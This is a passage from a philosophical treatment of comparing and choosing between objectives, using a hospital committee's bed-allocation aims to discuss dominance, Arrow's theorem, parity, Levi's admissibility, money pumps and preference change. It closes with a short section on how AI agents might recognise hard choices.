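The commenter offers these explanations as suggestions and doesn't claim that they settle the matter. The need for explicit reasoning gives the committee a good practical reason to prefer a simple aim, since tired doctors have to apply it at three in the morning, but ease of use isn't evidence for the aim. The explanations about status and approval are more worrying because, if they are right, people would favour simple theories even if complicated ones were better. The last explanation challenges the proposal most directly, since the hope was that standards for judging theories would also work for judging objectives.

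The explanations make the popularity of simplicity poor evidence that simplicity is a guide to value. It could still be one, since a preference can have a disreputable origin and still be useful. The explanations therefore weaken the case for preferring R to P, which depends on simplicity alone, but not the case for preferring R to Q, which depends on the verdict about the patient who has been ill since childhood.

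## Are comparisons between objectives partial or total?

The committee has four aims to choose from and two standards for comparing them. The scores below come from its ten cases.

| Objective | Verdicts fitted | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| L: most lives | 6 | 1 |
| Q: most healthy years | 8 | 2 |
| P: most lives, with listed exceptions | 9 | 4 |
| R: healthy years, with priority to the worst off | 9 | 2 |

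### Dominance

The safest comparisons don't depend on how much each standard matters. One objective dominates another if it does at least as well by every standard and better by at least one. Let s<sub>i</sub>(A) be objective A's score on standard i, with higher scores always better, so that an aim with fewer principles scores higher for simplicity. Then A dominates B if

$$s_i(A) \ge s_i(B)\ \text{for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad s_i(A) > s_i(B)\ \text{for at least one } i$$

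R dominates both Q, which fits fewer verdicts than R, and P, which needs more principles than R. Dominance does not rank the other four pairs, such as L and Q.

These results hold even if some verdicts matter more than others. A member who cares most about the nineteen-year-old could treat each of the ten verdicts as a separate standard, and R would still dominate Q and P because it fits every verdict that either of them fits.

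Dominance also can't form a cycle. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A does at least as well as C by every standard and better by at least one, so A dominates C. Dominance is therefore a partial order, like the earlier ranking of boxes.

### Putting a price on principles

To rank the other pairs, the members have to decide how many verdicts a principle is worth. Suppose they count the verdicts an aim fits, f, and subtract w for each of its n principles:

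$$\text{score} = f - wn$$

If w is 1, adding a principle raises an aim's score only if it lets the aim fit more than one extra verdict. L scores 6 − w, Q scores 8 − 2w, P scores 9 − 4w and R scores 9 − 2w.

R beats L when 9 − 2w > 6 − w, or when w is below 3. By the same method, Q beats L when w is below 2, P beats L when w is below 1, and P beats Q when w is below 0.5. R beats Q by one point whatever w is, and it beats P whenever w is above zero.

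| Value of w | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.5 | R, P, Q, L |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | R, Q, P, L |
| Between 1 and 2 | R, Q, L, P |
| Between 2 and 3 | R, L, Q, P |
| Above 3 | L, R, Q, P |

Any single value of w gives a total order, with a tie between two aims at each of the four boundaries. But the members may agree only that w lies between 0.25 and 1.5. They can then rank one aim above another if it scores higher for every w in that range. By this test, R ranks above the other three and Q ranks above L, but P is unranked against Q and L. If the members instead agreed that w lies between 1.2 and 1.8, they could rank all four aims without agreeing on an exact figure. If they allowed every positive w, the test would be the same as dominance.

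The committee doesn't need a total order to find the best aim. R ranks first for every w below 3, so someone who prefers L to R must be willing to give up more than three considered verdicts to save one principle. Few people would give up that many, although someone who distrusted the verdicts might.

### Does fixing the price require a higher-order criterion?

Fit and simplicity don't determine w, so the members need some other basis for choosing it. If they choose a value because it puts their favourite aim first, they are using that aim to support itself. They could instead choose a high w because simple aims are easier to apply, but then they need an objective to measure that benefit.

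Statisticians often have to choose between curves that might describe some data. A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can usually fit the data more closely, but part of that extra fit is worthless because the curve is matching errors in the measurements. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) describes one well-known rule, the Akaike criterion, which takes a measure of fit called the log-likelihood and subtracts one for each parameter. The amount subtracted comes from a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, this score estimates how well the curve will predict new data.

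The committee counts verdicts and doesn't have a log-likelihood, so it can't use the figure, but it could use the approach. It could try several values of w on the verdicts from its first five years, see which aim each value selects, and check how well those aims predict the next five years' verdicts. This would give the members evidence for a particular w based on predictive success, a standard they already apply to survival charts.

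So the members can set w without promoting a further objective, but they still need a further standard. Ten verdicts are far too few for this method, and even hundreds might leave a wide range of values that do about equally well. If the evidence leaves a range, a member who insists on one exact figure is going beyond the evidence.

### Kuhn on shared standards

Thomas Kuhn described the same problem in the natural sciences. His *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1972) lists five standards for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). He thought scientists share these standards but still can't use them to settle every choice, partly because the standards conflict.

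Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's. Copernicus's system was not more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the accepted physics of falling stones and water pumps, which required a stationary earth. Copernicus's system was simpler only in that it could explain the rough features of the planets' motions with one circle for each planet, while Ptolemy's needed two. Calculating where Mars would be on a given night took as much work in either system.

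A theory can also be more accurate than its rival about some things and less accurate about others. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had hardly tried to do with the older phlogiston theory. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and Kuhn says they could disagree without violating any of the standards.

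Okasha points out that we can deal with an ambiguous standard by splitting it, for example into mathematical economy and ease of calculation. We then have more standards to weigh against each other. If the committee split simplicity into the number of principles and their length, Q's principles would probably be shorter, since R's also have to include its weights. R would then no longer dominate Q.

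Adding standards usually reduces the share of pairs of aims that dominance can rank. Suppose each standard is equally likely to favour either of two aims, independently of the others, and never ties. Dominance would then rank half of all pairs with two standards, but only one in sixteen with five.

Kuhn didn't conclude that scientists may choose whatever they like. Two committee members with different values of w can rank L and Q in opposite ways without either making a mistake. But none of the five rankings in the table puts Q above R. A member who did that would go against standards she accepts, unless she had a further standard in mind.

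### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kuhn thought scientists have many acceptable ways of combining their standards. Okasha argues that they may have none. He uses a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about how a society can combine its members' rankings of some options into a single ranking. Okasha puts standards in place of people, so that the ranking of theories by simplicity is like one voter's ballot and the ranking by accuracy is like another's. A rule for combining them has to produce an overall ranking that is complete and consistent. Arrow's conditions then become:

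- The rule gives an answer however the standards rank the theories (unrestricted domain).
- If one theory is better than another by every standard, it is better overall (weak Pareto).
- The overall ranking of two theories depends only on how the standards rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single standard always decides the matter whenever it favours one theory over another (non-dictatorship).

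Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions if there are three or more options. With only two options, many rules do.

Combining standards by majority rule can fail to give a consistent ranking, a problem known for centuries. Suppose fit ranks three aims in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two standards to one.

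The committee's own aims can be used to show why a single standard tends to end up in charge. Suppose a rule uses only the rankings by fit and by simplicity, and treats every pair with the same pattern alike. In all four pairs that dominance leaves unranked, one aim fits more verdicts and the other uses fewer principles. The rule must therefore settle all four in the same way. It can let fit decide them all, or let simplicity decide them all. It can't call them all ties, because L would then tie with both Q and R, which would make Q and R equal, and R dominates Q. So a rule that respects dominance and ranks every pair has to let one standard win every conflict. (Arrow's own proof doesn't assume that the rule treats all pairs alike.)

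A strict empiricist might accept a rule of this kind, letting fit decide and using simplicity only to break ties. This would rank the committee's aims R, P, Q, L. Okasha objects that this works badly when the data contain errors. The rule would let the committee add any number of exceptions to an aim to fit one more verdict, even a mistaken one.

### Richer measurement

The score f − wn avoids Arrow's result because it uses more than rankings. If w is 1.5, Q scores 5 and L scores 4.5. If Q had fitted seven verdicts instead of eight, it would still have fitted more than L, and L would still have been simpler. But Q would have scored 4, so L would have won. The rankings by fit and by simplicity are the same in both cases, and only the size of the difference in fit has changed.

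Okasha takes this way out from Amartya Sen's work on social choice. Sen found that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough, and that we must also be able to compare people with each other. For theories or aims, this means comparing a gain by one standard with a loss by another, which w allows the committee to do.

Okasha notes that percentages can be enough for the comparison, without a fixed rate for trading one standard against the other, if each standard has a natural zero. If we measure simplicity as one divided by the number of principles, moving from L to Q raises fit by a third and halves simplicity. A rule based on these proportions could multiply fit by simplicity, much as Bayesians multiply a theory's initial probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. L would then score 6, R 4.5, Q 4 and P 2.25.

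This rule ranks L first, while f − wn ranks R first unless w is 3 or more. Both rules respect dominance, and neither lets one standard always decide. Okasha concludes that scientists who escape Arrow's problem this way are likely to face Kuhn's again, because they will have many acceptable rules and no way to choose among them. He leaves open whether further arguments could single out one rule, as statisticians have tried to do for the Akaike criterion.

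Others doubt that richer measurement is available often enough. Stegenga's *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha's paper of the same main title, contends that scientists can rarely make the necessary comparisons between standards. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* argues that the escape needs implausibly fine distinctions. These doubts seem right for fruitfulness, which hardly anyone could put a number on. They are less worrying for the committee, which can count verdicts and principles, although these counts don't measure what a principle is worth.

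Grades may be easier to give than numbers. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests a solution based on grades, and Boyer-Kassem (2026) develops one in detail in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*. A scientist gives each theory a grade, such as Good or Fair, on each standard, using the same scale throughout. Infinitely many rules for combining these grades satisfy conditions much like Arrow's, but only one also satisfies a condition Boyer-Kassem adds to limit the effect of mistaken grades. That rule ranks theories by their middle grade and breaks ties using the grades around it.

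He tries the rule on an imaginary astronomer who gives Ptolemy Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity, and gives Copernicus Good, Bad and Very Good. Both have a middle grade of Good, and Ptolemy wins the tie because his other grades are closer to it. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus wins. So even a unique rule for combining grades doesn't remove Kuhn's problem, because the astronomer still has to choose the weights.

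### Fewer possible rankings

Another reply is that the conditions Arrow's theorem places on a rule are too strong. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, points out that different data could have changed which theory fits best, but nothing could have changed which theory is simpler. A rule therefore doesn't need to handle cases in which the theories' order of simplicity is different.

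Morreau illustrates this with a toy model of science containing seven theories. There are 47,293 ways to rank seven things if ties are allowed, so an unrestricted domain for two standards contains more than two billion combinations of rankings. In his model, only 511 bodies of data are possible and simplicity always ranks the theories the same way, so at most 511 combinations can arise. Simplicity's ranking is also fixed in the committee's case. Different verdicts could have changed how well R fits, but an aim with four principles wouldn't have been R. Four aims can be ranked in 75 ways, so fixing one of the two rankings reduces the number of combinations from 5,625 to at most 75.

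Okasha accepts this criticism in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), a reply to his critics. But he adds that Arrow's conclusion often holds for restricted domains too, and that Morreau hadn't shown that it fails when one standard is fixed and the other can vary. Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. If one standard is fixed, the other can vary, and neither produces ties, some rules do satisfy Arrow's other conditions. Under these rules, however, any three theories include at least one pair that is always decided by the same standard.

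Morreau also proves a limit on neutral rules, which treat two pairs of theories alike whenever the standards rank them alike. If the possible cases are varied enough, a neutral rule that uses only rankings and respects unanimity must always let the same standard decide. He thinks scientists needn't always be neutral, since simplicity might matter more in physics than in ecology. But the committee is comparing aims for the same beds, so a member who let simplicity decide between L and Q but fit decide between Q and P would need to justify the difference to her colleagues.

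### Accepting an incomplete ranking

The committee can also drop the requirement that the overall ranking be complete. Dominance then satisfies Arrow's four conditions. It works for any set of rankings, it ranks one aim above another whenever every standard does, it depends only on how the standards rank the two aims being compared, and no single standard determines the result. It also avoids the contradiction about ties, because L can be unranked against both Q and R even though R is better than Q.

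The drawback of dominance is that a single standard can block a ranking. An aim can't dominate one that is slightly simpler, however many verdicts it fits. Allowing a range of values for w is a reasonable compromise, because it stops a single standard from blocking a ranking when nobody on the committee would defend that result.

Boyer-Kassem thinks a scientist may refuse to rank theories when deciding which to teach or fund, since a course or a budget can cover more than one. But he thinks she should rank them when deciding which to pursue in her own research. The committee is in a position like the researcher's, because it has to give each bed to someone. Its members must therefore choose an aim, but this doesn't show that the aim they choose has more support than the others.

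### When coherence gives only a partial order

Comparisons can be partial even if there seems to be only one standard. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann ask whether we can rank sets of claims by coherence. They imagine independent witnesses who each report one claim from a set. The reports raise our confidence that the whole set is true. Bovens and Hartmann compare this increase with the largest possible increase, which would occur if the claims had to be either all true or all false.

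For two claims, let a<sub>0</sub> be the probability that both are true, a<sub>1</sub> the probability that exactly one is true, and a<sub>2</sub> the probability that neither is. Let x be the chance that a witness reports a claim when it is false, divided by the chance that she reports it when it is true. A lower x therefore means a more reliable witness. The measure is

$$c(x)=\frac{a_0+(1-a_0)x^2}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2}$$

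and its highest possible value is 1. The table applies it to two invented pairs of claims.

| | Both true | Only one true | Neither true | c when x = 0.1 | c when x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair S | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pair T | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

S does better with very reliable witnesses, but T does better with witnesses like the better pair in the robbery case, for whom x is 0.5. Bovens and Hartmann count one set as more coherent than another only if it does at least as well however reliable the witnesses are, so S and T are unranked.

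S is more coherent by one measure and T by another. If at least one claim in S is true, the chance that both are is two in three, whereas for T it is one in two. But exactly one claim is true 20 per cent of the time in S, and only 10 per cent of the time in T. The reliability of the witnesses affects which measure matters more, much as w affects whether L or Q ranks higher. For a realist, then, even which aim coheres better with the verdicts may depend on how reliable the verdicts are.

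### Why a pair might be unranked

When the members can't rank two aims, they may not know enough. If w is exactly 0.5, P and Q both score 7, and the next verdict could put either ahead, so more cases would help. More cases would help less if the members already had plenty of verdicts but disagreed about w, because they would then need an argument about how much simplicity matters. There may be no such argument. Fit and simplicity may be different virtues with no correct weighting, in which case any value of w the members agreed on would be a convention.

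Philosophers have asked whether such cases are just ties that we fail to recognise. The usual reply is the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone thinks that a career in law is neither better nor worse for her than a career in music. If the two were equal, a slightly better-paid career in law would be better than the career in music. But she may well think that the extra money doesn't make law better than music. In that case, the original careers weren't equal.

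The committee's aims have the same structure if the members allow any w between 1.5 and 3.5. L is then neither better nor worse than Q. R is better than Q because it fits one more verdict, but L is neither better nor worse than R either. L and Q therefore aren't equal, because if they were, R would be better than L.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation parity. One of her examples compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, her name for a very bad painter. We can imagine a series of painters from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang thinks that such a small difference couldn't turn a painter who can be compared with Mozart into one who can't, so Michelangelo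 must be comparable with Mozart too.

That last step resembles the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains leaves no heap. Similarly, a small difference may sometimes affect whether two things are comparable, or "comparable" may have no sharp boundary. Chang argues that her case is different, but this worry makes the argument from Talentlessi less secure than the small-improvement argument.

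John Broome gave a different explanation of the small-improvement cases in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and losing three more hairs won't settle it. "Better" may be vague in the same way. On this view, the committee's idea of how much simplicity matters is too vague to pick out a single w. For every exact w, L beats Q, Q beats L, or they tie. One of the three relations therefore holds, but it is indeterminate which, whereas Chang would say that none of them holds.

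Ignorance could also produce this pattern. If the members don't know by how much L and Q differ, they may learn that R is a little better than Q and still not know whether R is better than L. The small-improvement argument is therefore good evidence against a known tie, but it doesn't establish parity.

Chang answers the vagueness account by looking at how we settle borderline cases. We can just decide to call the man bald, and nothing important is lost. But if we just decided that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, we would seem to have missed the question. This is a fair point about artists and perhaps about careers. It has less force for L and Q, because the members already know how many verdicts and principles each aim has and lack only the rate of exchange. Vagueness about w seems enough to explain why they can't rank the two.

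Regret is not a reliable sign of parity, because people also feel it after choices they were sure about. A doctor who gives the only bed to a patient with a far better chance of recovery may think about the other patient for years without doubting that she chose correctly. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper denies that a person can always rank her ends and trade them off against each other. In her view, an end that a person has ranked low may remain a source of intense longing, and the person may rationally act on it without changing the ranking.

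### Justified steps that lead in a circle

So far each comparison has used the same evidence for every aim. If the evidence and w are fixed, comparisons between aims can't form a cycle, because each aim's score is a number. But an agent's objective may affect what she counts as evidence, in particular whose judgement she trusts.

Suppose another hospital is considering three aims, each with two principles. The Comfort aim is to relieve the most suffering, the Choice aim is to give patients what they ask for, and the Years aim is to save the most healthy years. Nurses, a panel of patients, and reviewers who study old records have each reached ten verdicts about past cases. The table shows how many of these verdicts each aim fits.

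| | Nurses | Patients | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Choice | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Years | 5 | 8 | 6 |

A committee that aims at Comfort relies on the nurses, because they see the most suffering. But the nurses' verdicts fit Choice better than Comfort, by eight to six, so the committee adopts Choice. It now thinks patients are the best judges of what they should get, and relies on the panel. The panel's verdicts fit Years better than Choice, by eight to six, so the committee adopts Years. It then relies on the reviewers, who can see how long people lived and in what condition. The reviewers' verdicts fit Comfort better than Years, by eight to six, so the committee returns to Comfort.

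At each step the new aim fits more of the evidence than the old one, without using more principles. But no ordering of the three aims, even a partial one, agrees with all the steps, because each aim would have to rank above itself.

The committee might try to prevent this by requiring the new aim to do better on both the new evidence and the old, but every step would still pass. For example, the patients' verdicts fit Choice better than Comfort by six to five. The figures have the same structure as the majority cycle among fit, simplicity and scope, with the three groups of judges replacing the three standards.

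If the committee counted all the evidence every time, it would have no reason to leave the aim it started with, because each aim fits 19 of the 30 verdicts. A dominance rule, which requires a new aim to do at least as well as the old one with every group of judges, would also stop the committee from switching aims in a circle, because no aim here passes that test against another.

How often real agents face such cycles depends on how quickly their evidence changes with their aims. McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, quotes Kuhn as saying that if scientists' values had changed as fast or as completely as their theories, neither could have justified the other. Kuhn thought that in practice values change later and less than theories do. He had also described rival schools of scientists as each roughly meeting its own criteria. Schools in that position are more likely to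 keep their current views than to cycle between alternatives.

On its way back to Comfort, the committee learned that its reasons for trusting the nurses, then the patients and then the reviewers each came from the aim it held at the time. When it next compares two aims, it has good reason to decide whose verdicts count before it looks at which aim they favour.

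## What may an agent do when neither objective is better supported?

Suppose the hospital committee still aims to save the most lives (L) but is considering another aim (R), healthy years with priority to the worst off. R fits three more verdicts than L but needs one more principle. The members agree only that an extra principle offsets between 1.5 and 3.5 extra verdicts, so they can't rank the two aims. But a bed is free, and they have to give it to someone tonight.

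People may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. Sen (1997) calls this problem "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

### Optimal and maximal options

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that people often confuse the two because they coincide when every pair of options is ranked. When a pair is unranked, both options can be maximal although neither is optimal.

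Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf might find that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He may then prevent either attack, but he may not choose something worse than both, such as the destruction of the whole of Iraq.

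Keeping L and adopting R are both maximal for the committee. Adopting Q, the aim of saving the most healthy years, is not maximal, because R dominates Q. The members may therefore change from L to R, but they don't have to.

Sen argues that reasoning can be finished without identifying a best option, because its conclusion can be an incomplete ranking. He adds that needing to decide is no reason to insist on a complete ranking, since a maximal option is enough for a decision. Some rankings are incomplete only for now. Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better. One of them probably was, but choosing either would have been wiser than starving.

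The reforming member wanted more than permission to adopt R. An account of such choices would justify the change if it gave the committee a reason to adopt R rather than keep L. If it showed only that the members did nothing wrong, it would excuse the change without justifying it.

### Levi on suspending judgement

*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi, 2006) advises people who disagree to retreat to the views they share and suspend judgement on the rest. They can then inquire further, or decide from the shared position if they have no time. Under both L and R, it is better to treat more patients than fewer when the patients are otherwise alike, so the committee can keep doing that. L and R conflict in cases like the nineteen-year-old's, so the members should collect more verdicts about them.

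When a choice can't wait, Levi has the agent consider every value function it hasn't ruled out, which he calls the permissible functions. An option is admissible if it ranks best under at least one of them, and a rational agent chooses an admissible option. (His full rule also covers uncertainty, by using expected values.) Each weight the committee allows for a principle gives one permissible function. R beats L by 5 to 4 if the weight is 2, and L beats R by 2.5 to 2 if it is 3.5, so both aims are admissible.

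The admissible options are the same as the maximal ones when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. Levi imagines George and Tony, who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George wants to stay and Tony wants to leave at once, and each ranks a phased withdrawal second. The table gives possible values for the options, including their values under an equal mixture of the two men's views.

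| | George | Tony | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Phased withdrawal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Phased withdrawal is maximal, because neither of the other options is better according to both men. But it isn't admissible, because in any mixture of their views one of the others scores at least 0.5. If both men valued it at 0.6, it would score highest in the equal mixture and become admissible. Levi counts mixtures as permissible because they preserve every comparison on which the two men agree, although some philosophers who accept his rule don't accept that mixtures are permissible.

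The example is relevant to a committee considering running half its beds under each aim. If every member thinks this arrangement is closer to the worst option than to the best, Levi's rule excludes it. That seems right unless the members value compromise itself, in which case their scores should reflect that.

Someone might propose treating a principle's worth as an uncertain fact. If the members thought 2 and 3.5 equally likely, they could use the average, 2.75, and R would win by 3.5 to 3.25. Levi would object that this replaces suspended judgement with a new definite judgement. He thinks such valuations are neither true nor false, so they can't have probabilities. A realist who believes a principle has a correct worth can disagree, but she then has to defend her probabilities.

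In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi argued that an act can be rational without being optimal, as long as it is admissible. But admissibility doesn't rank the options. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* points out that Levi's rule generates a set of preference orderings that usually disagree. His account therefore justifies further inquiry but only excuses adopting R.

### Chang on commitment

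Ruth Chang, who introduced the idea of parity, thinks that when the reasons for two permitted options don't settle the choice, a person can not only pick one but also create a further reason for it by committing herself to it. Suppose careers in law and music are on a par for someone, and she commits herself to music. She now has a reason to practise the cello that another person with the same talents and opportunities may lack.

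Friendship makes it plausible that commitment can create reasons. Many people would be equally good company, but once we commit to a particular friend, we have reasons to help her that we don't have to help the others. Chang holds that commitment creates reasons only where the existing ones leave the matter open, so the committee couldn't make Q preferable to R by committing to Q.

However, the members could also have committed themselves to L, and that would have given them an equally good reason to keep L. The reason created by committing to R can't explain why they should have committed to R. Chang could answer that the demand for an explanation is misplaced, because commitment is what we can still do once the other reasons have run out. That would make the committee's choice blameless, but it would not give the members a reason to make it.

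The created reason matters more in the committee's later decisions. Once the members have committed to R, they have a reason to train staff to use it and to resist going back. But it is easier to accept that a cellist can create a reason for herself than that a committee can create a reason to refuse someone a bed. A patient who would have had the bed under L could fairly ask why the committee's commitment should count against him.

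### Acts of will

In 1973 Bas van Fraassen argued that some moral conflicts can be resolved only by an act of will, not by weighing values. Altner (2021) agrees in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* and asks what a person must do after such an act for it to settle the conflict.

Altner adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a French student who must choose between joining the Free French and looking after an elderly mother, and calls the student Paula. In the morning Paula decides to fight. By evening she regrets leaving her mother, reconsiders, and decides to stay. The next day she feels she is betraying her political ideals, and reconsiders again. She could continue like this until she can no longer do either.

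It is surprisingly hard to say which rule Paula breaks. Altner considers several:

- **John Broome's rule** tells a person to keep an intention unless she reconsiders it, or believes she has fulfilled it or can't. Paula reconsiders every time, so she obeys the rule.
- **Luca Ferrero's rule** tells her to reconsider if she would now decide differently. Since her reasons don't settle the matter, she might decide differently on any day.
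- **David Gauthier's rule** tells her to keep her intention if she can expect her life to go better with it than with the best alternative. Paula can't make that comparison.

A resolution never to reconsider would go too far, because Paula's mother might fall seriously ill. Under Altner's rule, Paula should reconsider only if expecting the new information when she first decided would have changed her conclusion about what she ought to do. She could have predicted that she would miss her mother, so missing her isn't enough reason to reconsider. But if she had known that her mother would fall seriously ill, she might have concluded that she ought to stay.

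If the committee adopts R by an act of will, a member can't reopen the question just by repeating that L is simpler, because everyone knew that at the time. A member could reopen it if ten new verdicts fit L and not R. Altner's rule is harder to apply when the change alters the agent's outlook. He discusses Saul, who persecuted the followers of Jesus before becoming the apostle Paul. It is hard to say what Saul would have concluded if he had expected his conversion, since he might not have been able to imagine its effect on him. Likewise, a committee that has used R for ten years may come to see new considerations as relevant.

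An act of will makes the choice the agent's own, and Altner explains well why the agent should then stick to it. But Paula's act of will is not a reason to fight rather than stay. The act excuses a change of objective, as long as the agent doesn't keep reversing it.

### Callard on aspiration

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard doubts that people usually acquire important new values at a moment of decision. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music more than she does. The student can't fully say what makes the music valuable, since that is part of what she hopes to learn. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning it anticipates a better reason she doesn't yet fully grasp.

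The student differs from Schmidtz's Kate, who wanted some kind of career and chose surgery, because an aspirant is already drawn to a particular value. Similarly, a committee member might suspect that priority for the worst off matters more than she can explain, and spend a year working with chronically ill patients to understand why.

Callard's account offers the most to someone who wants a justification. If the member comes to grasp a real value, that value can justify her earlier efforts, even though she couldn't state it at the time. But it is hard to tell whether she has grasped one, since people who join cults also feel they have come to see something important. Another member might spend the year with families whose relatives died for lack of a bed, and return convinced that the committee should count lives.

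So her later conviction isn't enough. But the year could give her new considered verdicts, and colleagues could check whether she reached them calmly and with knowledge of the facts. If those verdicts favour R, they justify adopting it in the ordinary way. Until then, her proleptic reason justifies spending the year with the patients, but not voting for R.

### How permitted switches can leave an agent worse off

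An agent that may choose either of two unranked objectives can still go wrong by switching between them whenever it likes. Unlike in the earlier circle of aims, this can happen even if the evidence never changes. Suppose the committee now aims at R, and L is still unranked against both R and Q.

1. A member proposes L. It is not worse than R, so the committee adopts it.
2. A year later another member proposes Q. It is not worse than L, so the committee adopts it.

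Each switch was permitted, but together they moved the committee from R to a worse aim, Q. A consultant could now offer to restore R for a fee. Since R is better than Q, the members might pay, and the series could start again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The same thing can happen whenever an option B is unranked against both A and a slightly better version of A, called A+, because the agent may swap A+ for B and then B for A.

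The committee can fall into this trap because the proposals arrive one at a time. If R had been available at the second meeting, Q would not have been a maximal choice. The standard remedy is never to move to an option worse than one the agent has already given up. After leaving R, the committee may keep L or go back to R, but it may not adopt Q. If new verdicts later made Q better than R, the rule would no longer exclude Q.

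Critics can object that this gives the past too much influence. Suppose another committee has the same verdicts and also aims at L, but has never held R. It may adopt Q, while the first committee may not. This looks odd if the rule is supposed to show which aim is better supported. But the rule only prevents a series of choices from adding up to a loss the members could have avoided, and doesn't make Q worse for the first committee.

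The remedy also requires a good memory, which a committee with changing members may not have, and it doesn't stop the committee from alternating between R and L forever. If each change required retraining the staff, the members could waste a lot of money without ever adopting an aim worse than one they had given up. Altner's rule helps because it doesn't allow them to reopen the choice unless they learn something relevant. So the money pump doesn't rule out permission to switch, but the agent has to take some account of its past choices when using it.

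### Choosing for a changed self

Even an agent that switches only once may have trouble deciding whether to use its current preferences or its later ones. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) discusses Anne, who prefers travelling to having a child but expects that she would prefer settling down if she had one.

Yoaav Isaacs thinks Anne should use her present preferences. This rule is simple, but the committee's present aim favours L, so the rule would give the committee the same answer as goal integrity. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests that Anne ask which preferences she would prefer to have. But motherhood might change that higher-order preference too, and she would then have to choose between her present and future ones.

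Richard Pettigrew treats Anne's past, present and future selves as members of a group and takes a weighted average of their preferences. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, her past and future selves value settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, while her present self reverses these values. With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future, travelling wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If the present gets 0.4 and the future 0.5, settling down wins by the same margin.

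Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one, for example by shared memories and values, but he thinks rationality imposes few strict limits on the weights. Strohmaier and Messerli find his proposal more promising than the other two, but they worry that it may leave the weights too indefinite. Under this proposal, the committee would argue about how much its future members count instead of how much a principle is worth.

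Anne also may not know what motherhood would be like. L. A. Paul argues that she can't reliably estimate its value by imagining it, and suggests she consider whether she wants to discover what it is like. Reuter and Messerli reply that the unknown part may not change the decision. Suppose Anne gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to the experience itself. Her partner wants a child, and money counts equally for both options. Having a child then scores at least 0.575 and not having one at most 0.425, even if the experience counts entirely against motherhood. The reply works only if Anne's weights are right, and Paul and her colleagues suspect that people give the experience too little weight because they find it hard to evaluate.

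Strohmaier and Messerli also survey models of how preferences change. Some adapt statistical methods for updating beliefs, while others trace changes in preference to changes in the reasons that motivate people. In their own model, the more committed people are to a preference, the harder it is to change. They present this model as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They point out that ranking two previously unranked options is itself a change of preference, and that not every model covers it. These models explain changes without justifying them, and Strohmaier and Messerli leave open whether evidence about what is right can change a person's commitments.

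### Artificial agents and unranked options

An artificial agent with fixed objectives may not recognise that it faces such a choice. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this the Identification Problem. Many agents combine several objectives into one weighted score. For any two options, either one scores higher or they tie, so the agent never finds a pair unranked.

Other agents, much like the committee when it uses dominance, list every option that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, eliminated the dominated ones, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But such a list doesn't show whether its options are unranked, equal, or far apart in value. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list,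 because each does better on some objective.

Training an agent on people's choices may not help, because the same choice can be made for different reasons. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after more thought. Likewise, if our committee moves from R to L and then refuses Q, it behaves just like a committee that ranks L first.

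Wang suggests giving an agent several sets of weights and having it treat a choice as hard when the sets rank different options first. This is close to Levi's set of permissible functions. The proposal handles small improvements correctly, since making one option slightly better usually won't make it rank first under every set. But somebody has to decide which weights to include. If the range is too narrow, the agent will miss hard choices, and if it is too wide, the agent will treat almost every choice as hard. Wang explores the idea only conceptually and doesn't test whether it is technically feasible.

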